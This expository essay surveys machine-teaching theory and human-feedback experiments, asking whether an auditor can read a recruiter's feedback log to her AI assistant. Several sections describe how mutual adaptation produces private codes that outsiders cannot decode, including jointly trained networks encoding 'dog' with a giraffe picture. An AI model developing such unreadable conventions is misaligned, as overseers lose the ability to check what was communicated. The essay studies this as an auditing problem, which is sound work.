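The stricter test matches two models of teaching that theorists had already developed for other reasons. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) describes a teacher and learner who share a ranking of the concepts. The ranking may leave some pairs of concepts unranked, but it can't contain a loop. When several concepts fit the examples, the learner chooses the one it prefers most, so the teacher doesn't need to rule out concepts ranked below the right one.

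This kind of teaching always passes the Goldman–Mathias test. The teacher's examples rule out every other concept the learner might have chosen, and adding true examples can't reverse that.

Zilles and colleagues introduced the other model, recursive teaching, which works through the class in rounds. In the first round, the teacher finds the concepts that are easiest to teach in the classical way, gives each a set of examples that rules out every other concept, and removes them from the class. The teacher then repeats this with the remaining concepts until none are left, and each round's examples have fewer concepts to rule out. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest set of examples the process requires.

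Zilles and colleagues' class of one-item concepts and the empty concept shows how this works. With three items, recursive teaching gives the following messages.

| Round | Message | Concepts in the class that fit it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1, yes | {x1} | {x1} |
| 1 | x2, yes | {x2} | {x2} |
| 1 | x3, yes | {x3} | {x3} |
| 2 | x1, no | {x2}, {x3}, the empty concept | the empty concept |

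The learner prefers the empty concept to all the others, so it chooses that concept when it sees "x1, no". An outside reader who has all four messages reaches the same answer without knowing the learner's preferences. The three "yes" messages each fit one concept, and once the reader has matched them, only the empty concept is left for "x1, no". The teacher could even convey the empty concept by showing nothing, as long as the reader knew that silence was one of the messages.

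Gao and colleagues show that preference-based and recursive teaching need the same number of examples in every finite class. Recursive teaching removes concepts in rounds, which produces a ranking in which concepts removed later rank higher. Conversely, a ranking without loops always has a concept at the bottom. That concept isn't preferred to any other, so its examples have to rule out every other concept in the class, and the recursive process can begin by removing it.

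Fallat and colleagues prove that a teacher who uses at most k examples per concept can meet the stricter test in a finite class exactly when the recursive teaching dimension is at most k. The argument about loops explains why. If only one teacher can use a set of messages, we can rank concept C above concept D whenever C's message also fits D. This ranking never loops, so the learner can use it to choose the right concept. Conversely, if the teacher and learner share a ranking, the message for a concept at the bottom fits no other concept. An outside reader can start there and work upwards, which leaves only one way to match messages to concepts.

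For infinite classes, the theorem guarantees only that preference-based teaching can be unambiguous on every finite part of the class. Suppose a warehouse numbers its shifts with all the positive and negative whole numbers, so there is no first or last shift. A learner who prefers later vacancies will understand a recruiter who marks the start, and one who prefers earlier vacancies will understand a recruiter who marks the end. Neither ranking contains a loop, yet both recruiters use the same messages, and no message fits only one vacancy, so an outside reader has no starting point. If there were a first shift, a recruiter's "yes" for it would fit only one vacancy, and the reader could start there.

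The two models can also differ on infinite classes. Gao and colleagues consider rules that label every number from 0 up to some limit a as "yes", where a is less than 1. If the learner prefers lower limits, the teacher needs only one example, the number a labeled "yes". Recursive teaching can't begin, because any finite set of labels leaves a gap just above a where the limit might lie, so no rule in the class is easy enough for the first round.

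### What readability costs

A pair who want an outsider to be able to read their lessons may need more examples, and how many more depends on the class. In the warehouse that closes overnight, they need no extra examples, because the recruiter's one-example lessons are already readable. On the ring, they need one extra example, because no single label there identifies a concept.

When the concepts are all the subsets of m items, the number of examples doubles, from m/2 to m when m is even. If the teacher leaves out any item, two subsets fit the remaining labels, so no concept can start the recursive process with fewer than m examples. A teacher who wants the lesson to be readable to an outsider therefore has to label every item.

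For the 16 parity functions on four-bit strings, a readable teacher needs four examples instead of one. It can show the four strings that contain a single 1, and their labels indicate which positions the rule counts. Fallat and colleagues prove that three labels are never enough, because any three that fit one of these functions also fit another. For parity functions on strings of 4n bits, they show that a non-clashing teacher needs at most n examples, while a recursive teacher needs 4n. They also found a class of only eight concepts on four items in which the number rises from one to three.

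*Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) showed that the ratio can exceed four and has no upper limit. The proof uses tournaments in which every pair of players meets once, with no draws. Each player's concept is essentially the set of players they beat. To convey player x's concept, the teacher can show "x, no", which is true because nobody beats themselves. Another player y's concept fits this example only if y lost to x, and x's concept fits "y, no" only if x lost to y. They can't both have lost the same match, so the concepts never clash, and one example is always enough.

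Readable lessons are much longer in most large tournaments. Simon proved that when coin tosses decide the results of a tournament of n players, the recursive teaching dimension is very likely to be close to log₂ n for large n. The proof shows that such tournaments exist but doesn't construct one. Simon (2022), in *Minimum Tournaments with the Strong S_k-Property and Implications for Teaching*, then gave an explicit family in which the number of players is a prime p that is one less than a multiple of 4. Player x beats player y if x − y leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by p.

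In the smallest interesting case, there are seven players and each beats three others. One label never identifies a player, since three players beat any given opponent and four (counting the opponent) do not. Two labels are enough, because for any two opponents, exactly one player beats both. The gap between a readable teacher and a non-clashing one grows slowly and is still modest with about 1,000 players. With 1,000,003 players, by Simon's argument, a readable teacher needs at least seven examples for some concepts, while a non-clashing teacher still needs one.

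Simon notes that the recursive teaching dimension of a finite class is at most log₂ of the number of concepts, so a readable lesson never needs more examples than the number of bits it takes to identify the concept. The ring, the subsets and the parity functions all reach this limit.

| Class | Bits in a lesson | Examples from a non-clashing teacher | Bits those labels give an outsider | Examples from a readable teacher |
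|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of four concepts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All subsets of m items, m even | m | m/2 | m/2 | m |
| 16 parity functions | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Simon's tournament with 1,000,003 players | 19.9 | 1 | just under 1 | 7 to 19 |

In the last three columns, the labels are always true and the teacher is always helpful. The outsider loses information only because so much of a short lesson's meaning is in the choice of example.

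### What the auditor has to know already

"Readable" here means readable by an auditor who knows the concept class and the full set of messages in use. The auditor must also know that the labels are true and that the teacher always uses the same message for the same concept. These requirements are much weaker than knowing what each message means, but a real log may not meet them.

The warehouse that closes overnight shows why the full set of messages matters. A recruiter who marks the end of each vacancy says "yes" to item 1, 2, 3 or 4, and an auditor can begin with "item 4, yes", which fits only {3,4}. A recruiter who marks the start is just as readable. But "item 1, yes" means {0,1} from the first recruiter and {1,2} from the second, so an auditor who finds only that message in the log can't tell which vacancy was meant, even though both recruiters pass the stricter test.

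A log contains only the messages the teacher used. In this example, the auditor needs to see one revealing message, either "item 0, yes" or "item 4, yes". If the four vacancies are equally common, the chance that ten lessons include neither is about 6%. Other classes may require a complete list of messages. With 16 equally common concepts, it takes 54 lessons on average for every message to appear at least once, and longer if some concepts are rare. If the teacher has one message per concept, the auditor can check whether the list is complete by comparing the number of different messages with the number of concepts.

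A wrong list of concepts can mislead the auditor here too. If an auditor of the original four-shift warehouse doesn't realise that a vacancy can combine the night shift with the following morning, the auditor will list only {0,1}, {1,2} and {2,3}, and "item 0, yes" will appear to identify {0,1}. But if the recruiter marks the end, she meant {3,0}, and the auditor will record a job with night work as a job without any. The auditor could discover the mistake only if the log contained all four messages, since the list has only three concepts.

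The recruiter's corrections to her assistant fit the model less closely. An auditor could treat "too thin" as a labelled example by pairing it with the application she was looking at, which gives something like "this application, no". But there is no list of possible rules to match her phrases against, and she may have used different phrases for the same rule or the same phrase for different rules. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a single reading, even if the firm has kept all her messages.

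## Why turn-by-turn feedback depends on the learner's current state

The exact results so far concern a single batch of examples. But when the recruiter types "more weight on experience" to her assistant, she is asking it to change the order currently on her screen. The same words would produce a different order if the assistant had started from a different one.

*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019; extended in 2020) models lessons of this kind. The teacher shows one labelled example at a time. After each one, the learner picks a concept that fits every example so far and tells the teacher its guess. The teacher can use that guess to choose the next example, and the lesson ends when the guess is right.

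The learner chooses with a preference function, σ, which the teacher also knows. Let Vₜ be the set of concepts that fit all the examples up to step t, and let Cₜ₋₁ be the learner's previous guess. The new guess is whichever concept C in Vₜ has the lowest value of

σ(C; Vₜ, Cₜ₋₁).

If several concepts tie for the lowest value, the learner may pick any of them, and the teacher has to plan for the worst choice.

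### The same message from two starting points

With one simple preference function, the learner chooses the concept that fits the feedback and differs from its current guess on the fewest labels. In the four-shift warehouse, every vacancy covers two neighbouring shifts. Suppose the assistant currently thinks that a vacancy covers morning and afternoon, {0,1}, and the recruiter tells it "item 2, yes". Two vacancies fit, {1,2} and {2,3}. The first differs from the current guess on two labels and the second on all four, so the assistant chooses {1,2}. If it had started from {3,0}, it would have chosen {2,3}.

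| Guess before the message | Guess after "item 2, yes" |
|---|---|
| {0,1}, morning and afternoon | {1,2}, afternoon and evening |
| {1,2}, afternoon and evening | {1,2}, afternoon and evening |
| {2,3}, evening and night | {2,3}, evening and night |
| {3,0}, night and morning | {2,3}, evening and night |

An auditor who finds only the message can't tell whether the assistant ended up with a job that includes nights. In the example of the two recruiters who marked the start or the end of a vacancy, the auditor didn't know the convention. Here the auditor can know the assistant's rule exactly and still lack one bit of information, if the four earlier guesses are equally likely. The auditor could recover that bit by replaying the lesson from its first message, but only if they know what the assistant believed at the start.

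Mansouri, Chen and colleagues show that several older models of teaching are special cases of theirs. The older models differ in what the learner's preferences may depend on, and each corresponds to a family of preference functions. A family's teaching dimension is the number of examples required to teach the hardest concept using the best preference function in that family. The table gives the teaching dimensions for Warmuth's class of ten concepts, which has a VC dimension of 2.

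| What the learner's preferences may depend on | Model | Examples for Warmuth's class | Known upper bound for VC dimension d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all concepts that fit are equal) | Classical | 3 | none |
| A fixed ranking of concepts | Preference-based or recursive | 3 | grows with d² |
| The concepts still possible | Non-clashing | 2 | grows with d² |
| The current guess | Local preference-based | 2 | grows with d² |
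| Both the current guess and the concepts still possible | Local version space | 1 | d |

Mansouri, Chen and colleagues get the bound of d in the last row by dividing the concepts into groups. Each example contradicts the learner's current guess and moves the learner to a group whose VC dimension is at least one lower, so after at most d examples the group contains only one concept.

Richer preferences shorten lessons, but they also leave an outsider with more possibilities to consider. By Mansouri, Chen and colleagues' formula, there are 75 ways to rank four concepts if ties are allowed. A learner with a separate ranking for each current guess could therefore have any of 75⁴, or about 32 million, combinations. This number overstates the auditor's difficulty, because many combinations would produce identical lessons and others would break the rules against collusion. Still, an auditor who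 had to infer the rule from a log would need to see how the learner responded from each current guess.

### When the order carries the message

The order of feedback can matter even if everyone knows where the learner started. In Warmuth's class, suppose the learner starts from 11000, which means yes for x1 and x2 and no for the other three items. The learner again changes as few labels as possible. The teacher gives it two labels, "x3, yes" and "x4, yes".

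| Order of the labels | Guess after the first | Guess after the second |
|---|---|---|
| x3, then x4 | 01100 | 00110 |
| x4, then x3 | 11010 | 10110 |

Both labels are true of both final concepts. If the labels were given as a batch, the two concepts would clash because they would have the same teaching set. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues still count the learner as collusion-free. Under their definition, once a learner's preferences single out one concept, it must keep that concept as long as any further examples are true of it. For learners that ignore their current guess, this definition is the same as the Goldman–Mathias test.

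In the sequential version, the third party can add examples only after the learner has reached its guess. Suppose the teacher wants to convey 00110 and plans to show x3 and then x4, but a colleague first gives the example "x4, yes". This label is true, but it moves the learner to 11010. The teacher's planned examples then move it to 10110, where it stays. A teacher who is watching can correct this with "x1, no", which leaves only 00110, while one following a script would finish the lesson without noticing that it had failed.

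The one-example scheme for Warmuth's class takes this further by giving each of the ten concepts its own message, which is one of five items with a yes or no label. For example, "x1, yes" stands for 11000 and "x3, no" for 11010, although both messages are true of both concepts. The learner chooses the concept assigned to whichever message comes first and keeps it if the other follows. Since every message fits five of the ten concepts, an outsider who relies on the label alone learns only 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the concept.

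That resembles a coding trick, but the model rules out some such tricks. A learner's response can depend only on its current guess and the concepts the labels leave possible, not directly on which item the teacher chose. On the ring, "item 1, no" and "item 3, yes" leave the same two concepts, so a learner has to treat them alike. The agreed lists that made one message stand for {2,3} and the other for {3,0} therefore wouldn't work.

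Sequences can also hold more information than batches. Ten different examples can come in 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone could carry up to 21.8 bits. For the class of all rules on n items, a batch code needs more than 0.2n examples when n is large, even if its only restriction is that the labels be true. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues note that a sequence may need only on the order of n/log n examples. A log that kept every example but not the order would lose whatever the order conveyed.

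In 2019 and again in 2020, Mansouri, Chen and colleagues wrote that collusion in sequential teaching was "not well understood". They also describe a stricter rule, under which a learner must keep any guess that still fits the examples. This rule is easier to check than their own definition, which depends on the teacher and learner together. It would rule out the one-example scheme, because the learner drops its starting guess of 11000 on seeing "x2, yes", even though 11000 fits that example.

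Much of the later argument has been about batches. *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (2023) defends learners who change their minds after supporting evidence, as Ferri and colleagues do. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues wrote their three conditions for batches, and the open question that Khazaliya and Kuske took up in 2026 is also about batches. Someone auditing a long conversation has much less settled theory to rely on than someone auditing a single lesson.

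### Praise for a step that later earns blame

Experiments suggest that the learner's state matters to human teachers too. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of its behavior. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour round them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

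The workers rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Each dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, so all the workers rated the same first step.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

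The step earned praise when it improved on bad behaviour and criticism otherwise. The ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 in every group, but the difference between the bad dogs and each of the other groups was statistically significant. Because the researchers had told the workers how good the dog was, the result concerns how feedback depends on what a teacher believes about the learner. That belief can be wrong, and a log of the learner's actual behaviour won't necessarily show what the teacher believed.

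MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it also chooses its first action as usual. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive if the action is better than what the learner normally does. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the learner nearly always chooses the worst action, and about −5 once it nearly always chooses the best. If the learner always takes the same action in a situation, that action's advantage is zero, so a teacher who followed the formula would stop commenting on it.

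The workers' ratings didn't match the advantage function exactly. A dog that had been alright all along was doing what it always did, so its step had an advantage of zero, but the workers gave it a mean rating of −18.3. Perhaps they were punishing it for failing to improve. An auditor could use the advantage function to predict that a rating will depend on the learner's usual behaviour, but not to work out what the teacher wanted from a rating.

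MacGlashan and colleagues also built COACH, an algorithm that treats human feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that learned from raw pixels in Minecraft. A log of the robot's training can also mislead, because people's comments arrive late. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, while people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to comment on, so it had made roughly six to 24 more decisions by the time a comment arrived. COACH corrects for this delay, but someone who paired each comment with the action logged at the same moment would usually pick the wrong action.

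### Rewards as messages

Adding up the numerical rewards in a log shows what the teacher wanted only if the teacher gave rewards so that the desired behaviour earned the highest total. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people reward this way in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Their participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles to follow a path to a house and keep out of a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people rated all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog, on a scale from a shock (−1) to treats (+1).

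The researchers looked for loops that would bring a dog back to where it started with more reward than punishment. A dog that only wanted rewards would keep going round such a loop and never settle in the house. The ratings of 36 of the 39 people contained at least one. A six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned an average of +1.20. To check that people weren't simply misjudging the scale, the researchers also asked them whether a dog would like various mixtures of reward and punishment, and used each person's answers to identify loops through the garden.

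One explanation is that a treat meant "that was the right move", in which case the sum doesn't matter. This fitted the ratings of 15 people well. But another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punished steps into the garden, so for them a treat seems to have meant "you may walk here". The loops are good evidence that people weren't designing incentives for a dog that maximises reward, but they don't show that everyone was sending the same kind of message. An auditor who found a treat for a backward step on the path might think the teacher had made a mistake, when the teacher was using a different convention.

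The labels on the scale made little difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with purely physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a tap, 36 of 40 people produced a loop. With purely verbal ones, such as praise and scolding, 35 of 40 did. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* similarly reports that people expected harmless punishments that conveyed a message to work as well as harmful ones.

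Ho and colleagues then had people train a single dog that improved over eight simulated days. People rewarded correct steps less as the dog got better, but on the last day the six-step loop still earned an average of +0.67. In a longer run with seven days of perfect performance, the loop's average fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero, although people still rewarded the correct steps along the path. The same teacher therefore rewarded the same step differently at different times. Someone who compared two rewards in the log without knowing how good the dog was each time might conclude that the teacher had come to value the step less.

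These dogs followed a script regardless of the feedback. Even so, when participants in the shorter version rated how responsive the dog had been, nobody chose "not responsive at all", and the average rating was 3.45 out of 5. The recruiter could make the same mistake. If the assistant's developer updated it in April, she might credit her "too thin" with an improvement that would have happened anyway, and the log would look consistent with that.

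The experiments with dogs date from 2017 and 2019 and used simple tasks, so their numbers don't apply to a recruiter who writes sentences to a language model. The danger of adding up rewards carries over more easily, because it depends on how someone uses the record of feedback. Ho and colleagues simulated how a patient reward-maximiser would respond to each person's ratings from the first experiment. For 38 of the 39 people, it would have gone back to a tile it had already visited. A developer who trained a new model to maximise the praise in such a record could get the same behaviour, even if the teacher's own learner had understood the feedback perfectly.

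### What silence can mean

Teachers often comment less as a lesson goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which this happened, and note at least two possible explanations. The learner may have stopped doing anything that needed a comment, or the teacher may have got tired, and either could explain the recruiter's silence in May.

Feedback also depends on the teacher. Ho and colleagues cite work by Robert Loftin and others, who found that people use different strategies when they train machines with rewards and punishments. In an invented example, half of the assistant's orderings are good. One recruiter mostly corrects mistakes, another mostly praises success, and each says nothing about the remaining cases. The same orderings would then get mostly criticism from the first recruiter and mostly praise from the second.

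| Recruiter | Comments on good orderings | Comments on bad orderings | Chance that an ordering was good if she said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly corrects | 10% | 80% | 82% |
| Mostly praises | 80% | 10% | 18% |

The figures in the last column come from Bayes' rule. The recruiter who mostly corrects is silent after 90% of good orderings and 20% of bad ones, so the chance that an ordering is good, given silence, is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. An auditor who thinks the two recruiters equally likely learns nothing from silence, because the chance stays at 50%.

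The assistant's ability changes these figures. If 95% of its orderings are good, silence from the recruiter who mostly praises still lowers the chance that an ordering was good, to 81%. But she may have stopped praising what the assistant now does routinely, and comment on only 10% of good orderings and 10% of bad ones. Her silence then leaves the chance at 95% and carries no information. To interpret her silence, an auditor needs to know how good the assistant was and whether her habits had changed as the assistant improved.

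Learning systems have to make some assumption about what silence means. In COACH, an absence of feedback leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged. The 2024 training method that rereads past conversations counts a user who moves on as satisfied. The chats that Liu, Zhang and Choi studied in 2025 give this some support, because nearly all the feedback in them was negative. If people comment mainly when something is wrong, silence is mild evidence that things are going well, though some silent users will have given up.

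The experiments with dogs avoided part of this problem because people had to respond to every step and "do nothing" was a point on the scale, so a zero in those records is a decision. When the recruiter opens the next file without typing anything, the log records no such decision, and she may not even have looked at the order.

The Goldman–Mathias test can be used to sort these silences, although it was designed for batches of examples, so applying it here is an inference. It excludes messages that depend on the teacher leaving out something true. Suppose a recruiter corrects every bad ordering, so that silence means "good". Any correction a colleague added to disrupt this would be false, so the test allows the message. It also allows silence to mean "bad" when a recruiter praises every good ordering, because any praise a colleague added would be false. Each recruiter's assistant would understand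 her, but an auditor who didn't know which recruiter had written the log couldn't tell whether silence meant "good" or "bad". The auditor would have the same problem with the two recruiters who marked the start or the end of a vacancy.

Other silences fail the test. A recruiter might praise only exceptional work, so that silence after a good ordering means "nothing special". If a colleague then added an accurate "good", the assistant would mistake an ordinary ordering for an exceptional one.

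Feedback that depends on the learner's progress is harder to fit into the test, because the test assumes that an example is either true or false of a concept, regardless of who is learning it. Calling the dog's detour "good" was fair if the dog used to trample the green squares, but misleading if it already knew the shortest route. A colleague who wanted to add only true comments would first have to find out what the dog had already learned.

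## How mutual adaptation produces a convention nobody chose

A recruiter and her AI assistant can develop a code without agreeing on one. Suppose the assistant responds slightly better to one kind of message than to another, so the recruiter uses that kind more often. If the assistant learns from her habits, it will respond to those messages better still, which gives her another reason to use them. A small difference at the start can eventually give that kind of message a fixed meaning.

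Cognitive scientists have a standard model of this process. The teacher picks examples according to what the learner will conclude from them, and the learner allows for the fact that the teacher is doing so. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and their colleagues developed the model to explain how people teach. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, write it as two equations:

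P_teacher(e | c) ∝ P_learner(c | e)^α

P_learner(c | e) ∝ P_teacher(e | c) · P(c)

Here e is an example, c is a concept, and P(c) is how likely the learner thought the concept was before seeing the example. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after each step we rescale the numbers to add up to 1. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that are likely to lead the learner to the right concept, and the exponent α sets how strongly. If one example is twice as likely to work as another, a teacher with α = 1 chooses it twice as often, and a teacher with α = 2 chooses it four times as often. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows how the teacher chooses examples.

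Each equation depends on the other, so we solve them by alternating between them. We start with a guess about how the teacher chooses examples, work out what the learner would conclude, then work out how a teacher would choose for that learner, and so on. Milli and colleagues note that the equations generally have many solutions, and that fixing the starting guess selects one. Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who chooses at random among the examples true of the concept.

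Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, study the version with α = 1. They describe it as a way to turn a common convention into a more effective one without agreeing beforehand which example stands for which concept. The partners must still share the starting guess, but this is much less than the two lists that the coding trick requires, and they could learn it just by watching each other's behavior.

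### A slight tilt on the ring

The ring of four concepts shows that a slight initial preference can be enough to produce a convention. As before, the recruiter describes each two-shift vacancy by naming either its first shift or its second, but she starts with almost no preference. For {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,0}, she names each shift half the time. For {0,1}, she names item 0 in 60% of cases and item 1 in 40%, perhaps because mornings come first on her form. All four vacancies are equally common.

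An assistant that knows these habits will interpret "item 0, yes" as {0,1} with 55% probability and as {3,0} with 45%. It will interpret "item 1, yes" as {1,2} with 56% probability, because the recruiter names item 1 slightly less than half the time for {0,1}. To convey {1,2}, naming item 1 works 56% of the time and naming item 2 works 50%, so she now has a reason to name the first shift here too, although she started with no preference. For {3,0}, item 3 works 50% of the time and item 0 only 45%, so the preference for naming the first shift has spread from {0,1} to both neighbouring pairs.

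We can measure the total tilt with a single number, ρ. We multiply together the four probabilities that she names the first shift, and divide by the product of the four probabilities that she names the second:

ρ = (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.5

Rescaling leaves ρ unchanged. When we rescale the assistant's probabilities for "item 1, yes", we divide the number for {1,2}, where item 1 is the first shift, and the number for {0,1}, where it is the second, by the same amount. The first number is in the numerator and the second is in the denominator, so the change cancels out. The same happens when we rescale the recruiter's probabilities for one vacancy. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, prove this for any number of concepts with an equal number of messages. They also show that ratios of this kind completely determine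 where the process ends.

With α = 1, the process only rescales, so the tilt spreads but doesn't grow. The process ends with the same odds on the first shift for every vacancy. Four equal odds with a product of 1.5 must each be 1.5^(1/4), or about 1.1 to 1, so she names the first shift 52.5% of the time. The assistant identifies the right vacancy 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% without the tilt. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto give a similar example with three concepts in a ring, where a tilt of 1.5 moves the final probabilities from 50% to only 53.4%. They present this as good news, because cooperation still works when the partners' beliefs differ slightly.

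With α = 2, the recruiter squares the probabilities in every round, and this also squares ρ.

| Rounds | ρ | Typical odds on the first shift, ρ^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 26 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 657 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 431,000 | 26 to 1 |

After five rounds, the odds on the first shift are 38 to 1 for {0,1}, where the tilt began, and still 18 to 1 for {2,3}, on the opposite side of the ring. The assistant now identifies the right vacancy about 93% of the time. The recruiter now marks the start of each vacancy, though she and the assistant never discussed it.

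If she had named item 0 40% of the time instead of 60%, ρ would have been 2/3, and five rounds would have made her the recruiter who marks the end. The two codes are equally good for the pair. A smaller initial tilt of 51 to 49 would delay either code by only three or four rounds, because each squaring doubles the logarithm of ρ. With no tilt, ρ stays at 1, but two real partners are unlikely to be perfectly balanced.

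The same equations apply to an outside reader who starts with the wrong guess. Suppose a second assistant initially believes that the recruiter names item 0 for {0,1} 40% of the time. After five rounds of the same reasoning, it will interpret her messages correctly only about 7% of the time. A reader who ignored her habits and relied on the labels would be right half the time. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this result. They raise the probabilities to a power λ once, then rescale them until they settle. As λ grows, each partner concentrates on the matching of messages to concepts that has the largest product. If the partners' starting beliefs favour different matchings, their final plans don't match at all. In simulations with 50 messages and 50 concepts, Wang and colleagues changed some of one partner's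 starting beliefs and found that this harmed communication more as λ increased. The sharpening that helps partners with the same starting beliefs therefore makes communication worse for anyone whose beliefs differ.

### How strongly people sharpen

Whether a tilt grows depends on whether α is above 1. Linguists use the same recursion to model conversation, with a speaker in place of the teacher and a listener in place of the learner. Some had conjectured that more rounds of reasoning would always improve communication. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, show that this is wrong. What increases in every round is

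G = H + α · V,

where H measures how random the speaker's choices are, given what they mean, and V measures how well the listener can be expected to do. The listener's step always improves V or leaves it unchanged, but the speaker's step can sacrifice some of V to gain more H.

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that α = 1 is the turning point in a basic setting with equally likely meanings, as many utterances as meanings, and no penalty for speaking. A fully informative code is best when α is above 1, but when α is below 1 it is best for the speaker to choose at random, as long as every utterance could apply at least slightly to every meaning. On the ring, the recruiter can only give true labels, so she can't choose completely at random. But if α is below 1, ρ still moves towards 1 in every round and the tilt fades.

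Estimates of α for people vary. Zaslavsky and colleagues used data from an online game in which people saw a one-word description and guessed which object the speaker meant. The standard model fitted best with α = 0.9 and one round of reasoning. A modified model that also accounts for how often the speaker uses each utterance fitted best with α = 1.2 and five rounds. The two models' predictions correlated almost equally well with people's answers (0.98 and 0.97), so we can't tell from these data which side of the turning point people were on. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that an earlier one-step model used an exponent of 3.4 for a different task, in which people interpreted sentences such as "Some of the apples are red".

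These games test what people work out in their heads about a stranger. In the first one, both models fitted worse when they assumed many more rounds of reasoning, so people probably don't reason their way to a complete code before the first message. The recruiter doesn't need to, because over several months each round of reasoning could be replaced by a few weeks in which she learns which messages work and the assistant learns how she uses them. This is an inference from the equations, since none of these experiments followed a pair for that long.

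Partners can also revise their expectations during a single lesson. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), the teacher and learner recalculate their shared table of probabilities after every example, based on the learner's current beliefs. An outside reader who missed the first example would use the wrong table for the second, even if they had the right equations and starting beliefs.

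### When only one code is possible

Recursive reasoning doesn't always produce a private code, as the faces in Zaslavsky and colleagues' game show. The first has only a moustache, the second has a moustache and glasses, and the third has glasses and a hat. The speaker can say "moustache", "glasses" or "hat". "Glasses" fits two faces, but a speaker who meant the third could have said "hat", which fits no other, so "glasses" probably means the second. That leaves "moustache" for the first.

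In the same way, an auditor could read the log from the warehouse that closes overnight. There is only one way to match the three words truthfully to the three faces, so a slight preference at the start can't lead to a different code. Yang and colleagues proved that when there are as many messages as concepts, cooperative inference with α = 1 leads to perfect communication exactly when there is only one such matching. Fallat and colleagues' stricter test also requires that there be only one. A pair who pass that test can therefore reach their code by reasoning alone, just as an outsider can.

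The ring has two matchings, so reasoning alone leaves the pair near 50%. They can get further only if something else favours one of the two codes, and an outsider may know nothing about it. An auditor could find out which code the teacher ended up with much more easily than why. To detect the original 60:40 tilt, the auditor would need roughly 200 early lessons about {0,1}, along with independent evidence that the teacher meant that vacancy in each.

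### Training two networks together or in turns

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher and student are both neural networks. The usual method at the time was to train them jointly. The teacher received a concept and produced examples, the student guessed the concept from them, and after each batch the training procedure adjusted both networks to reduce the student's errors. Nothing required the examples to be informative to anyone else, or even true of the concept. The two networks could therefore act as an encoder and decoder for an arbitrary code in which, as Milli and colleagues put it, the teacher could use a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog".

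They instead trained the networks in turns. They first trained the student on random examples of the concept, such as random pictures of dogs. Then they froze the student and trained only the teacher. The student had already learned to interpret ordinary examples and could no longer change, so the teacher had to find examples that were useful to it. This is roughly one round of the two equations, starting from a teacher who chooses at random.

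The researchers compared the two methods on four tasks and decided in advance what an intuitive human strategy would be for each. In every task, the teacher had only two examples to convey the concept.

| Concept to teach | Intuitive strategy | Result when trained in turns | Result when trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | Show opposite corners | Close to the corners | Much further from the corners |
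| A distribution with two peaks | Show one example at each peak | Close to the peaks | Further from the peaks |
| A set of images with certain properties, such as "red" | Show two images that share only those properties | Matched the strategy 87% of the time | 0% |
| A category in a tree of animals, such as "ape" | Show animals from different branches of that category | 100% | At most 20% |

Random examples matched the strategy for image properties 36% of the time, so joint training did worse than chance there, as it did on the tree of animals. Yet the jointly trained student could work out the rectangle from two points. A developer who measured only the student's accuracy on the rectangle task would have seen two successful pairs. They would have had to look at the points to notice that one pair was using a code.

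The researchers also tested whether an early period of ordinary teaching would keep the code readable. They first trained a student on random examples, as before, then let both networks adapt together. The resulting examples were no more interpretable than those from networks trained jointly from the start. This result appears only in a footnote, without figures, but it is probably the most important one for the recruiter's auditor. It suggests that communication that starts out readable can become unreadable if the teacher and student both keep adapting. The full sentences the recruiter wrote in January may therefore be a poor guide to what her messages meant in May.

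Caution is warranted in this comparison because the networks were small and the tasks artificial, while the recruiter's assistant starts with extensive knowledge of ordinary language. People also can't adjust to a partner as precisely as a training procedure adjusts two networks, although [they do develop shorthand](). Milli and colleagues suggest that this limitation is one reason human teaching is easier to understand.

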